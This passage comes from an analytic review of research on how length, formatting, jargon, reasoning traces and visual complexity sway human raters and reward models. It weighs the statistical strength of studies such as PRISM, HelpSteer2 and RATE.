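Readers judged answers better when a cue was informative, so relying on cues isn't a fault in itself. They were less confident when the model wrote that it wasn't sure, but in the experiment those words were unrelated to the probability the model assigned to its answer. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, people's ability to tell right from wrong rose to 0.69, from 0.59 with the model's ordinary explanations. The increase was 0.05 for PaLM 2 and about 0.10 for a version of GPT-4o.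 The researchers chose the matching rule to suit the same data, which makes the improvement look larger, but the average for GPT-3.5 over all the rules they tried was still 0.65.

More recent evidence covers reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models generate before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw different material alongside the answers.

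| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments. Traces made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was highest, at 47.3 percent, in the group that saw no explanation.

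The study is too small to settle much. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a seven-point gap between two groups could easily be due to chance, and the results include no significance tests. The share of right answers accepted rose by about 15 points for traces, which is more credible than the rise from 54 to 58 percent in the share of wrong answers accepted.

Length alone doesn't explain the pattern. The group that read arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, even though those arguments could run to 250 words on each side, twice the limit for the one-sided argument. People seem to have responded to whether the text gave them reasons to doubt the answer.

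Participants' opinions of the explanations show this faulty inference more clearly, because a tidy argument for the answer seemed to them a better account of the AI's reasoning than the text it had produced while working. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer most often, in 83 percent of responses, compared with 56.5 percent for the traces. But a different model wrote those arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of how it reached the answer.

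### Long words and difficult sentences

Many writers assume that impressive vocabulary works the same way. In a poll that Oppenheimer reports, 86.4 percent of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted that they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. His experiments suggest that using complicated language for this purpose is a mistake.

In the first, he took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English literature. For a highly complex version, he replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus wherever a suitable one existed. For a moderate version, he replaced every third eligible word. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence. Combining the two answers gives a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident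 acceptance). The originals averaged 0.67, the moderate versions −0.17 and the highly complex ones −2.1.

The statistical support is weaker than the paper indicates. Oppenheimer reports F(2,70) = 2.46, where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and gives p as below 0.05. That F value corresponds to a p of about 0.09, which misses the usual 5 percent threshold. A simpler test was significant, with ratings falling as complexity rose (correlation of −0.24). But swapping in thesaurus words also tends to produce bad prose, which may deserve a lower rating.

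Two further experiments address that objection. In one, 39 students read one of two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes. Those who read the simpler translation rated its author more intelligent, by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when they knew the author was Descartes and by 0.7 when they didn't. This result also narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level. Knowing that Descartes was the author affected the ratings about twice as much as the wording did.

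In the other experiment, Oppenheimer reversed the thesaurus method, replacing long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Among 85 students, the average rating of the author's intelligence was 4.80 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original, a difference almost exactly at the threshold for statistical significance. If mechanical replacement itself spoiled prose, the simplified version should have scored lower.

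Oppenheimer attributes these results to processing fluency, the ease of reading. He found that a hard-to-read font also lowered ratings of the author's intelligence, from 4.50 to 4.04. But when faint printing made the cause of the difficulty obvious, ratings rose from 4.0 to 5.0. He argues that readers blamed the printer and overcompensated. That last experiment had only 27 participants, so it is weak evidence for such a specific mechanism.

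Harder wording lowered ratings in all three experiments that varied vocabulary or translation, and that consistency is stronger evidence than any single result. Still, all the samples were small and consisted of Stanford students, who could probably understand the long words. Oppenheimer also warns that experts may find jargon easy to read and take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider. Steyvers and colleagues cite his paper to support the idea that longer answers seem more credible, but he tested longer words, which made the author seem less intelligent.

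Complex grammar seems to matter even less. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *The relevance of syntactic complexity for truth judgments*, wrote simple and complex versions of trivia statements and asked people whether each was true. If ease of reading makes a statement seem true, people should believe the simple versions more often. In the first two experiments, people read the complex versions more slowly but were no less likely to believe them, despite high statistical power in both experiments. Repeating a statement did make people more likely to believe it, so the method could detect an effect of fluency.

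Schmidt and Heck's preregistered third experiment used improved statements, with simple and complex versions of equal length. This time people judged the simple versions true slightly more often. One guess is that extra words had made up for the difficulty of complex grammar in the earlier experiments. None of the three experiments showed that complex grammar makes a statement more believable.

### Apparent content and mere difficulty

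These findings conflict if "complexity" is a single thing. They fit together much better once added content is separated from harder wording.

| Change to the text | What it seems to add | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Superfluous psychological wording | More explanation | Slightly more satisfied |
| Irrelevant neuroscience | A further cause | Slightly more satisfied, mainly if not expert |
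| Technical names for brain areas and scans | Little beyond the plain names | No clear change |
| Longer explanation of a model's answer | More reasons | More confident, no better at spotting errors |
| Longest available synonyms | Nothing | Lower opinion of the writer |
| Complex grammar | Nothing | No change, or slightly less belief |

Readers think better of writing that seems to tell them more, even when it doesn't. Making words and sentences harder to read doesn't have this effect on its own, and may make readers think less of the writer. The third neuroscience study is the best evidence for this distinction because it varied both in the same set of explanations. Readers thought better of the explanations when they mentioned the brain, but making the mention more technical didn't improve their opinion further.

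The other comparisons are looser. One experiment asked about satisfaction, another about confidence and a third about the author's intelligence, and a reader might find an answer convincing but think its author pompous. No experiment in this section varied apparent content and reading difficulty independently and then asked people to choose between whole answers. The distinction between the two also depends on the reader, since biology students rated a good explanation lower for containing neuroscience that less expert people might have welcomed.

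The elaborate bread answer combines the two. Its four numbered factors look like extra information, while "multifactorial" and "holistically" mostly make it harder to read. If the distinction is right, a rater who knows little about baking picks that answer because of the list, despite the vocabulary. Rewriting the four points in everyday words should then make the answer more popular, even though it would still explain nothing.

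## What human raters reward in AI answers, compared with reward models

People who rate ordinary chatbot answers tend to favour length and lists but not jargon, which fits fairly well with the idea that readers give credit for apparent content but not for difficult wording. But when researchers lengthened answers without intending to add content, people usually preferred the shorter version, while reward models more often scored the longer one higher. Any estimate of how much of the bias comes from the raters has to account for both results.

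### Ratings of ordinary answers

Chen and colleagues compared PRISM ratings only between answers to the same prompt, so a participant who gives two answers 90 and 80 counts the same as one who gives them 40 and 30. They also adjusted for each model's average score, so a capable model that writes long answers can't by itself create a link between length and ratings.

An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher out of 100, against 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. For comparison, a participant's highest and lowest scores in one conversation typically differed by 52 points. Word count measures length almost perfectly, but relevance was measured crudely, by using a small language model to compute the similarity between the prompt and the answer. The figures therefore don't show that people care more about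 length than about relevance.

Later in each conversation, participants rated pairs of answers from the same model. This is a stricter test, because a difference in ability between models cannot explain why participants prefer the longer answer.

| One standard deviation more of | Points, answers from different models | Points, two answers from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | +1.84 |
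| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | +1.12 |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repeated text) | +1.58 | +0.83 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | −0.81 |

The length effect falls by two-thirds in the second comparison, the relevance effect by slightly more, and the other two by about half or more. Something about this comparison seems to weaken every effect, so the drop for length doesn't show that most of the length effect came from better models writing longer answers. Two answers from one model may be too alike to get very different scores, or people may rate follow-up answers differently from opening ones. Even so, people still preferred the longer of two answers from the same model.

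Length was also the feature most closely associated with how factual participants found their chosen answer, though only weakly. When that answer was one standard deviation longer than its rivals, they rated it 0.09 standard deviations more factual. Lists and headings had a similar association with ratings of helpfulness (0.07). Participants gave these ratings after choosing, and someone who already likes an answer may rate it well on everything.

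Raters' written comments suggest that many consciously wanted longer answers. Chen and colleagues searched the comments and found that 24 percent of participants had asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, while 7 percent had asked for a shorter one. More participants also praised detail (32 percent) than brevity (12 percent). Both request figures are probably too low, because the search caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder recognised. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in their other ratings, so the requests seem to reflect a real preference.

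That preference may not hold today. The answers date from late 2023 and were short, and a length cap cut off about 13 percent of them mid-sentence. Readers had good reason to ask for more, but the same people might complain that today's chatbot answers are too long.

Participants also differed in how much they valued length. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight participants gave to length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17, in units of each person's usual spread of ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of participants preferred shorter answers, other things being equal. Most participants had only about six conversations, too few to identify those people reliably. The weight was higher for long prompts and for controversial topics, where an adequate answer has more to cover. This is what one would expect if people value length partly for the content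 it brings.

### Other collections of ratings

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, extended the comparison to more datasets and to 40 traits of answers. For each pair of answers, they had a language model decide which answer showed a trait more, or whether the trait didn't apply. They then compared these labels with people's choices, using a measure they call strength:

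Strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more than the other. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which people chose the answer that showed the trait more. Zero means the trait and the choices are unrelated.

In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, structured formatting had the highest strength, at 0.17. One answer was more structured in 7,082 of the pairs, and visitors chose it about 62 percent of the time. Verbosity had a strength of 0.16, factual correctness 0.11, and conciseness −0.09. The site's operators have since introduced rankings that adjust for style. Findeis and colleagues found a similar preference for verbose and confident answers in PRISM, although PRISM participants liked polite language more and casual language less.

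The language model's labels don't establish that visitors value formatting more than correctness. Findeis and colleagues checked the labels against their own judgements on 101 pairs. When both considered a trait relevant, the model picked the same answer as the researchers 95 percent of the time for verbosity but only 64 percent for factual correctness, where guessing would give 50. Such noisy labels could hide much of a real preference for correct answers. According to the labels, the more correct answer also tended to be more structured and verbose, so visitors who wanted correct answers could favour longer ones without caring about length.

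Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all favoured the more verbose answer in MultiPref, another of their datasets, but the experts did so least. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, though no single person judged them all. Findeis and colleagues split the experts' verdicts into two sets, and did the same for the non-experts, so the table gives two figures for each of these groups.

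| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

Knowledge of a subject also reduced the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience in the experiment by Väth and colleagues, so experts may rely less on surface features because they can judge the content. But the difference between experts and non-experts is modest. Experts would still favour long answers, and replacing non-experts with GPT-4-Turbo would make that preference slightly stronger.

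In the datasets discussed so far, raters gave one overall verdict. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had people score each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The dataset contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and at least three people scored every answer. The table shows how closely each measure tracked helpfulness in this dataset and in the earlier HelpSteer.

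| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In the newer dataset, verbosity accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in helpfulness, and correctness for nearly 90 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that their raters paid less attention to complexity and verbosity than the earlier raters. Their procedure may well have contributed to this. They clarified the instructions during the project, had raters score the two answers one after the other, and discarded about half of the ratings, including those from people who often disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

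The drop has other possible causes. The newer answers averaged about 1,490 characters, three times as long as the older ones, and an extra sentence adds less to an answer that already covers the question. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, so long, wrong answers to hard questions could hide a preference for length among answers to the same question. An answer can be correct without being much help, so the 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness suggests that raters barely separated the two. Even so, HelpSteer2 is good evidence that human raters don't always have a strong preference for longer answers.

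### Confident and technical wording

Raters may also mistake confidence for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, or to use either technical language or words suited to a child. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

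Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They suspected more errors in answers that sounded unsure than in ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer. More complex, technical language didn't significantly change the number of factual errors that crowdworkers reported, and the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex answers. This fits the idea that difficult wording alone doesn't persuade people.

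Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). The second correlation can't show that raters prefer complex language, because crowdworkers also tended to see simple answers as less assertive, and an answer written for a child probably leaves out things that an adult wants to know. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that people may call an answer assertive because they think it is good.

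In an earlier part of the same study, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The misplaced answer was irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements. Crowdworkers still marked it as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge truth regardless of the prompt. So even when people rate correctness separately, as in HelpSteer2, their general impression of an answer may still affect the rating.

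Experts can even prefer text with longer words. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) showed 20 language-processing researchers passages from papers in their field, next to versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. The polished versions tended to use longer and more complex words, yet the researchers found them clearer (by 0.38 standard deviations), more exciting (by 0.26), and about equally trustworthy. Oppenheimer's students, by contrast, thought less of writers whose words had come from a thesaurus. But polishing changes more than vocabulary, and many of the prompts asked for better readability or coherence, so the researchers may have liked the improved sentences in spite of the longer words.

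### A controlled test with rewritten answers

None of these ratings can separate the effect of a surface feature from the effect of the content that comes with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer by using the double rewrite from *RATE*. For the length test, GPT-4o answered 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena users. The researchers told it to make each answer longer "but change *nothing* else", and then to shorten the result under the same condition. People then compared the two rewrites. The tests for structure (such as lists), jargon and vagueness used the same method, with 100 pairs each. A vague answer here touches on many aspects of a topic without explaining any, much like the elaborate bread answer.

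Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most of the judges were online workers who had passed a screening test for AI tasks. The questions used to test vagueness concerned research on language processing, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. The team then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs called Skywork.

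| Feature | People preferred the version with more of it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |

As predicted, people liked lists and disliked technical terms that replaced plain ones. They also disliked added length, which the prediction gave no reason to expect. The reward models' strong preference for lists agreed with people's choices, so it is not evidence that the models exaggerate human taste. On average, the models showed no preference for or against jargon, so they failed to penalize it as people did.

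A reward model can look more extreme than people in these percentages even if it has learned their preferences exactly. In the earlier example, raters picked the list 60 percent of the time. The best-fitting reward model gave lists a bonus of 0.41 points, so the answer with the list scores higher in 100 percent of such pairs. But this can't explain the results for length and jargon, because exaggerating a mild dislike of padding would push the reward models' figure below 33.7 percent, not above 50.

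The test is small, with 89 pairs for length and 91 for jargon after removing ties and three-way splits. People preferred the longer version in 30 pairs and the jargon in 19. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from indifference with so few pairs. The 26-point gap between the reward models and people is harder to attribute to chance.

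The raters also often disagreed about length. The agreement rate Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs, compared with 56 of 98 for vagueness. Taking a majority vote also makes a mild preference look stronger. If each rater independently picks the shorter answer 61 percent of the time, the majority picks it 66 percent of the time, which matches the majority result here. People therefore seem to have disliked the added length only mildly.

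Across all five features, including flattery of the user, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of the study's comparisons. Because raters disagree with each other, especially about length, a second panel of three people would also have disagreed with the first in many cases, though the study doesn't measure how many. The difference between the models' and humans' overall preference rates is therefore better evidence of a bias than the number of individual conflicts.

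Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much more of each feature one answer in a pair had, and correlated this with which answer won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The two averages have opposite signs, but they combine features on which people and reward models agree, such as structure, with features on which they don't, so neither number measures the effect of length alone.

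The rewrites were also imperfect. The padded answer about exercise added a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, so some of the longer versions contained new information, and people might have disliked pure padding even more. In the published example of vagueness, the specific answer is a block of prose while the vague one is a series of labelled points. Since reward models chose structured answers almost nine times in ten, formatting may explain part of their apparent preference for vagueness. The appendix also gives an instruction about flattery in place of the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying error, but it makes the structure result harder to check.

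General-purpose language models that act as judges showed the same tendency. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they differed most from people on length and vagueness. Language models also seem to overestimate how much readers like answers that look thorough. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from the question sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked the answers to each question by votes. When they asked language models to write answers for higher engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the real sites, explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes, and emotional appeal and memorable phrasing mattered more. Votes are only indirect evidence of quality, because people vote for jokes and good stories as well as useful answers.

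### Why people like long answers but not lengthened ones

The simplest way to reconcile the two sets of results is that naturally longer answers often contain more information, while answers that have been lengthened mostly don't. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) makes this distinction precise by dividing an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things that don't depend on length, such as trustworthiness. Information mass does depend on length, and the paper measures it as conditional entropy, roughly how hard the text is to predict from the question. A word that a language model expects with a probability of one in two adds one bit, while a word with a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten.

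Repeating that the dough needs more time makes the plain bread answer longer, but a reader could have predicted nearly all of the new text, so the answer's information mass hardly changes. The advice about pressing the dough with a finger is less predictable, so it adds more information mass. On this account, raters who prefer the version with the finger test are responding to the added information, which also happens to make the answer longer.

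Information mass doesn't distinguish useful details from false or irrelevant ones, which are also hard to predict. A sentence about the history of ovens would raise the information mass of the bread answer without helping the baker. The framework relies on desirability to account for the difference, but desirability is much harder to measure than entropy. The paper developed the framework to explain language models' verdicts on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 test instructions, so applying it to human raters requires a further inference.

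Jargon provides the best evidence for the distinction, because Bharadwaj and colleagues measured people's response to it in both settings. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4 percent of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the version with jargon won only 20.9 percent of the time. Technical terms in ordinary answers often come with technical knowledge, whereas the rewrites substituted them for equivalent plain words. A reward model that had learned the ordinary association, and couldn't detect when it no longer held, would score jargon too highly in the rewritten pairs, as these reward models did.

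In the same training sample, the relation between length and choice was about the same as in the rewritten pairs, not positive as in PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Structured answers did have an advantage, winning 65.5 percent of the time. Skywork combines several sources, including OffsetBias, a dataset made to counter the biases of automated evaluators, which may have removed some of the usual advantage of long answers. These reward models came to favour lengthened answers even though the sample of their training data showed no clear preference for length, so simply copying the raters doesn't explain it.

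The way people made their choices may also explain part of the contrast. Padding is easier to spot when two versions of one answer are side by side than when two models have written different answers, as in PRISM, or when someone reads a single text. In the single-text experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, superfluous wording slightly raised satisfaction. Bharadwaj and colleagues also required a written justification for every choice and warned that they would reject careless ones, whereas raters with a long queue may take less care. The controlled test shows that people can recognise padding and mildly dislike it when the comparison is easy, but raters may still reward it in their ordinary work.

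## Whether the aesthetic account explains the ratings

There are three explanations for people's preference for longer answers. The arousal account, which comes from Berlyne, is that raters enjoy elaborate answers up to a point. The cue account is that raters can't fully judge the content and take length as a sign of quality. The plain view is that longer answers usually are better and raters can tell. More than one of these may be true. All three imply that the longer of two short answers will tend to win, so this finding can't help anyone choose between them, even though it is the best-supported one about raters. They differ in what they imply about four other things.

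| | Arousal account | Cue account | Plain view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long answers | Liking falls past a peak, even if every sentence is useful | Preference keeps rising while length still looks like knowledge | Preference rises until the answer covers the question, then falls |
| Raters who can check the content | Like more elaborate answers in their own field | Care less about length | Care about length at least as much |
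| Differences between raters | Lasting tastes, some of them for simplicity | Follow knowledge of the subject | Follow what each person needs from the answer |
| Padding | Varied padding helps up to the peak, repetition doesn't | Helps unless the rater notices it | Doesn't help |

The arousal account's prediction about experts follows from Berlyne's claim that people like more complexity in what is familiar to them.

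### Very long answers

The accounts differ most clearly over very long answers, where evidence is missing. The PRISM answers had a median of 57 words and a cap on length, so they could not show whether liking peaks at 300 words or at 1,000.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for a reward model. Suppose raters most like answers of 300 words, and like answers less the further they are from that length, equally in both directions. If they see only answers of 50 to 200 words, they always prefer the longer one in a pair. A reward that rises linearly with length therefore ranks every pair correctly, and more pairs from the same range would never expose a mistake. But if the reward model then compares an answer of 600 words with one of 200, it gives the longer one a much higher score. The raters would prefer the shorter one, because it is 100 words from their ideal length and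 the longer one is 300 words away.

Raters in the example might prefer 300 words because they lose patience, not because of arousal, and the reward model would make the same error. The example therefore shows how a reward model could overvalue length even if its raters didn't, but it isn't evidence for Berlyne's account.

HelpSteer2 comes a little closer to a test, because its answers averaged roughly 250 words. Length and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated there, which could mean that liking was near its peak, or only that the answers already covered the question. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to lengthen answers well past the usual range with useful material and see whether liking still falls. No one seems to have run this experiment.

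### Expertise and padding

Experts in MultiPref, who should be able to judge an answer's content, favoured verbose answers a little less than non-experts did. This counts against the arousal account and fits the cue account. But the experts still showed about five-sixths of the non-experts' preference, and the easiest explanation is that the longer answers were often better. Experts may also rely on cues when they are tired or the question is outside their speciality.

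*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a second analysis of MultiPref, examines how much the choice of raters matters overall. It covers the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2 percent of these pairs, and their verdicts differed in 23.6 percent when "equally good" is counted as a verdict. Three LLM judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

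Expertise may not have caused all these reversals. Across the whole dataset, the two experts judging a pair gave different verdicts half the time, so two groups of crowdworkers might also contradict each other fairly often, but Jha does not compare two such groups. The analysis also does not consider length. It shows that a reward model would learn somewhat different preferences from experts than from crowdworkers, but not that the differences concern elaborate answers.

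People mildly dislike padding in side-by-side comparisons, as the plain view implies. But when they read an explanation on its own, they are slightly more satisfied if it is padded, which fits only the cue account.

People chose the version with jargon only about a fifth of the time, even though jargon should fit the arousal account best, because unfamiliar terms add novelty and uncertainty. A defender of Berlyne could reply that the jargon raised arousal past the level people like most. This is hard to refute, because Bharadwaj and colleagues compared only two levels of each feature, too few to show whether preference rises and then falls. But if the arousal account can explain both a preference for jargon and a preference against it, neither result is evidence for the account.

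### Differences between raters

The viewers of abstract images in the experiment by Güçlütürk and colleagues fell into two groups, one preferring simple images and one preferring complex ones. A similar split among raters would cause trouble for a reward model, as a second illustration shows. Suppose two-thirds of raters choose the elaborate answer 30 percent of the time, and the other third choose it 90 percent of the time. The pooled rate is

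(2/3 × 30%) + (1/3 × 90%) = 50%

The reward model therefore learns to give the elaborate and plain answers the same score, though no rater is indifferent between them. A model fitted only to the majority's ratings would score the elaborate answer 0.85 points lower than the plain one, and a model fitted only to the minority's would score it 2.20 points higher. A chatbot trained on the pooled score gets no signal about elaboration, even though most of its users would like less of it and some would like much more.

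Raters do disagree about this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined why raters had disagreed on 100 answer pairs from each of two datasets. Raters as a whole leaned towards long answers, but individuals often disagreed about how long an answer should be and how it should be organised. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) endorses the view that such differences often reflect people's values, and that developers should model them rather than average them away. Its method trains LLM judges to estimate what share of raters would prefer each answer in a pair. But even a perfect estimate of 50 percent could mean either that every rater was indifferent or that the raters were split as in the example. Telling those cases apart requires repeated choices from the same people.

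Repeated choices in PRISM suggest that people's tastes in length are partly lasting. Chen and colleagues checked whether people valued length differently only because some habitually write long prompts, but adjusting for prompt length and conversation type left the differences almost unchanged. This counts against the simplest form of the plain view, in which people want longer answers only when the question needs them. The result is consistent with differences in taste, but also with differences in how much people trust length as a cue.

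PRISM participants were split far less evenly than the image viewers. Two-thirds of the image viewers preferred simplicity, while only about 9 percent of PRISM participants seem to have preferred shorter answers. But as in the first illustration, PRISM's answers are so short that someone whose ideal is 150 words and someone whose ideal is 1,000 would both usually choose the longer one. Much of the disagreement that longer answers would reveal may therefore be missing from PRISM.

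### Studies of complexity in text

A few studies have looked directly at complexity and preference in text, mostly in literature. The largest, *Good Books are Complex Matters* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024), compared 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. It measured how predictable each novel's wording was to a language model, how hard its sentences were to read, and several other features. Novels from the literary canon and by Nobel laureates had the least predictable wording. Bestsellers and novels that readers rated highly on Goodreads had more predictable wording than average.

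People who choose books for syllabuses and prizes seem to favour more complexity than the general public does. Berlyne's theory implies that experienced readers would do this, but the MultiPref experts did the opposite with chatbot answers. However, a place in the canon doesn't measure enjoyment. A teacher may assign a difficult novel because it gives a class more to discuss. The features also predicted popular taste poorly. A classifier using them could tell canonical novels from others 75 percent of the time, but could tell highly rated Goodreads novels from lower-rated ones only 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Bestsellers were easier to read but had a more varied vocabulary, so the different measures of complexity don't always agree.

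Preferences for single lines of lyrics are even more personal. Sahu and Vechtomova (2024), in *Computational Modeling of Artistic Inspiration*, asked ten people who write or do other creative work whether each of 200 computer-generated lines was inspiring. On average, two people agreed on about 65 percent of the lines, compared with about half if their tastes were unrelated. For five of the ten, the researchers also tested which features of a line were associated with finding it inspiring. Uncertainty about the next word had a negative effect for one person and no clear effect for the other four. Abstract wording had a clear positive effect for four of the five.

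Sahu and Vechtomova cite Berlyne's inverted U as a reason for measuring unpredictability, but their analysis fits only straight-line effects. If people liked moderately unpredictable lines best, the rise and fall in liking would partly cancel, and unpredictability would appear not to matter. Vechtomova (2025) hypothesizes in *Between Predictability and Randomness* that short lines midway between predictable and random should be the most useful for starting a poem. The only support offered is one poem that Vechtomova composed from such lines, set beside one by ChatGPT, and this comparison illustrates the idea but does not test it.

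One experiment with chatbot explanations found that people's accuracy, not their liking, peaked at medium length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-5, and asked whether the answer was correct. The researchers had put an error into the conclusion for seven of the problems. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant judged the answer correctly, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the wrong answers.

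| Length of the explanation | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13 to 42) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36 to 71) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17 to 49) | 80% |

There is little evidence for Friedman and colleagues' suggestion that medium length may be a "sweet spot". Seven wrong answers spread over three lengths average just over two per length, so the peak could come from one or two problems whose errors were easy to see. The intervals for medium and long explanations also overlap. The explanations ran from 42 to 150 words, so even the long ones were shorter than the 200-word answers in the first illustration.

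*Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) avoided the usual difficulty of keeping content equal by using puzzles about packing items of different sizes into bins. Many of these puzzles have several solutions that pack the same total, so one solution can be more complicated than another but equally good. The 73 participants saw two equally good solutions side by side and said which was easier to understand.

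People asked which solution was easier to understand tended to pick the simpler one. The odds of choosing a solution fell by 31 percent for each standard deviation of disorder in its display, 27 percent for each standard deviation of departure from an obvious packing rule (largest items into the largest bins first), and 21 percent for each standard deviation of complexity in the bins' contents. Together, these properties explained only about 8 percent of the variation in choices. The result is also weaker evidence about preference than it may seem, because asking which solution is easier to understand tells people to value simplicity. They might have chosen differently if asked which solution was better or cleverer. The design would suit a test of chatbot answers well if someone could find answers whose content is as exactly equal.

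### Visual complexity in image reward models

Developers of image generators also train reward models on people's choices, and those choices are much closer to what experimental aesthetics has studied. Raters may consider whether a picture matches its prompt, but they mostly choose the picture they like.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, examined which pictures two such reward models, HPSv2 and PickScore, score highly. They had each image generator fill in a missing part of a picture 16 times, made a preference pair from the results that a reward model scored highest and lowest, and trained the generator on many such pairs with DPO. GPT-4 then scored the finished pictures separately for complexity of composition and overall quality.

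| Generator | Reward model used in training | Complexity of composition | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 83.0 | 79.9 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 75.0 | 82.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 74.5 | 84.7 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 73.5 | 84.2 |

HPSv2 made both generators' pictures more intricate. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid and became too bright and too detailed, while FLUX.1 Fill's plainer pictures improved slightly. This is what one would expect if pictures look best at a middle level of complexity, and it is perhaps the closest result to Berlyne's curve in research on reward models. The evidence is still weak, because GPT-4 scored the pictures instead of people, brightness and colour changed along with composition, and FLUX.1 Fill's quality score differed by only half a point.

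The preference for complexity seems to come from the raters. Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from each reward model's training data and had GPT-4 score the pictures. In HPSv2's data, the pictures that people chose scored 3.6 points higher for composition than the ones they rejected. In PickScore's data, the gap was 0.2. The researchers conclude that PickScore favours simple pictures, but a gap that small would train a reward model to score simple and complex pictures about equally. Their comparison also lacks composition scores for the generators before training, so PickScore may not favour either kind.

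Some image reward models are designed to favor visual complexity. *VisionReward* (2024) scores a picture by adding up weighted answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. The questions include whether the picture is "not empty", "not monotonous", "rich" and "very rich", and whether its details are "exquisite". Unless "very rich" has a negative weight, making a picture more crowded can't lower its score on these questions.

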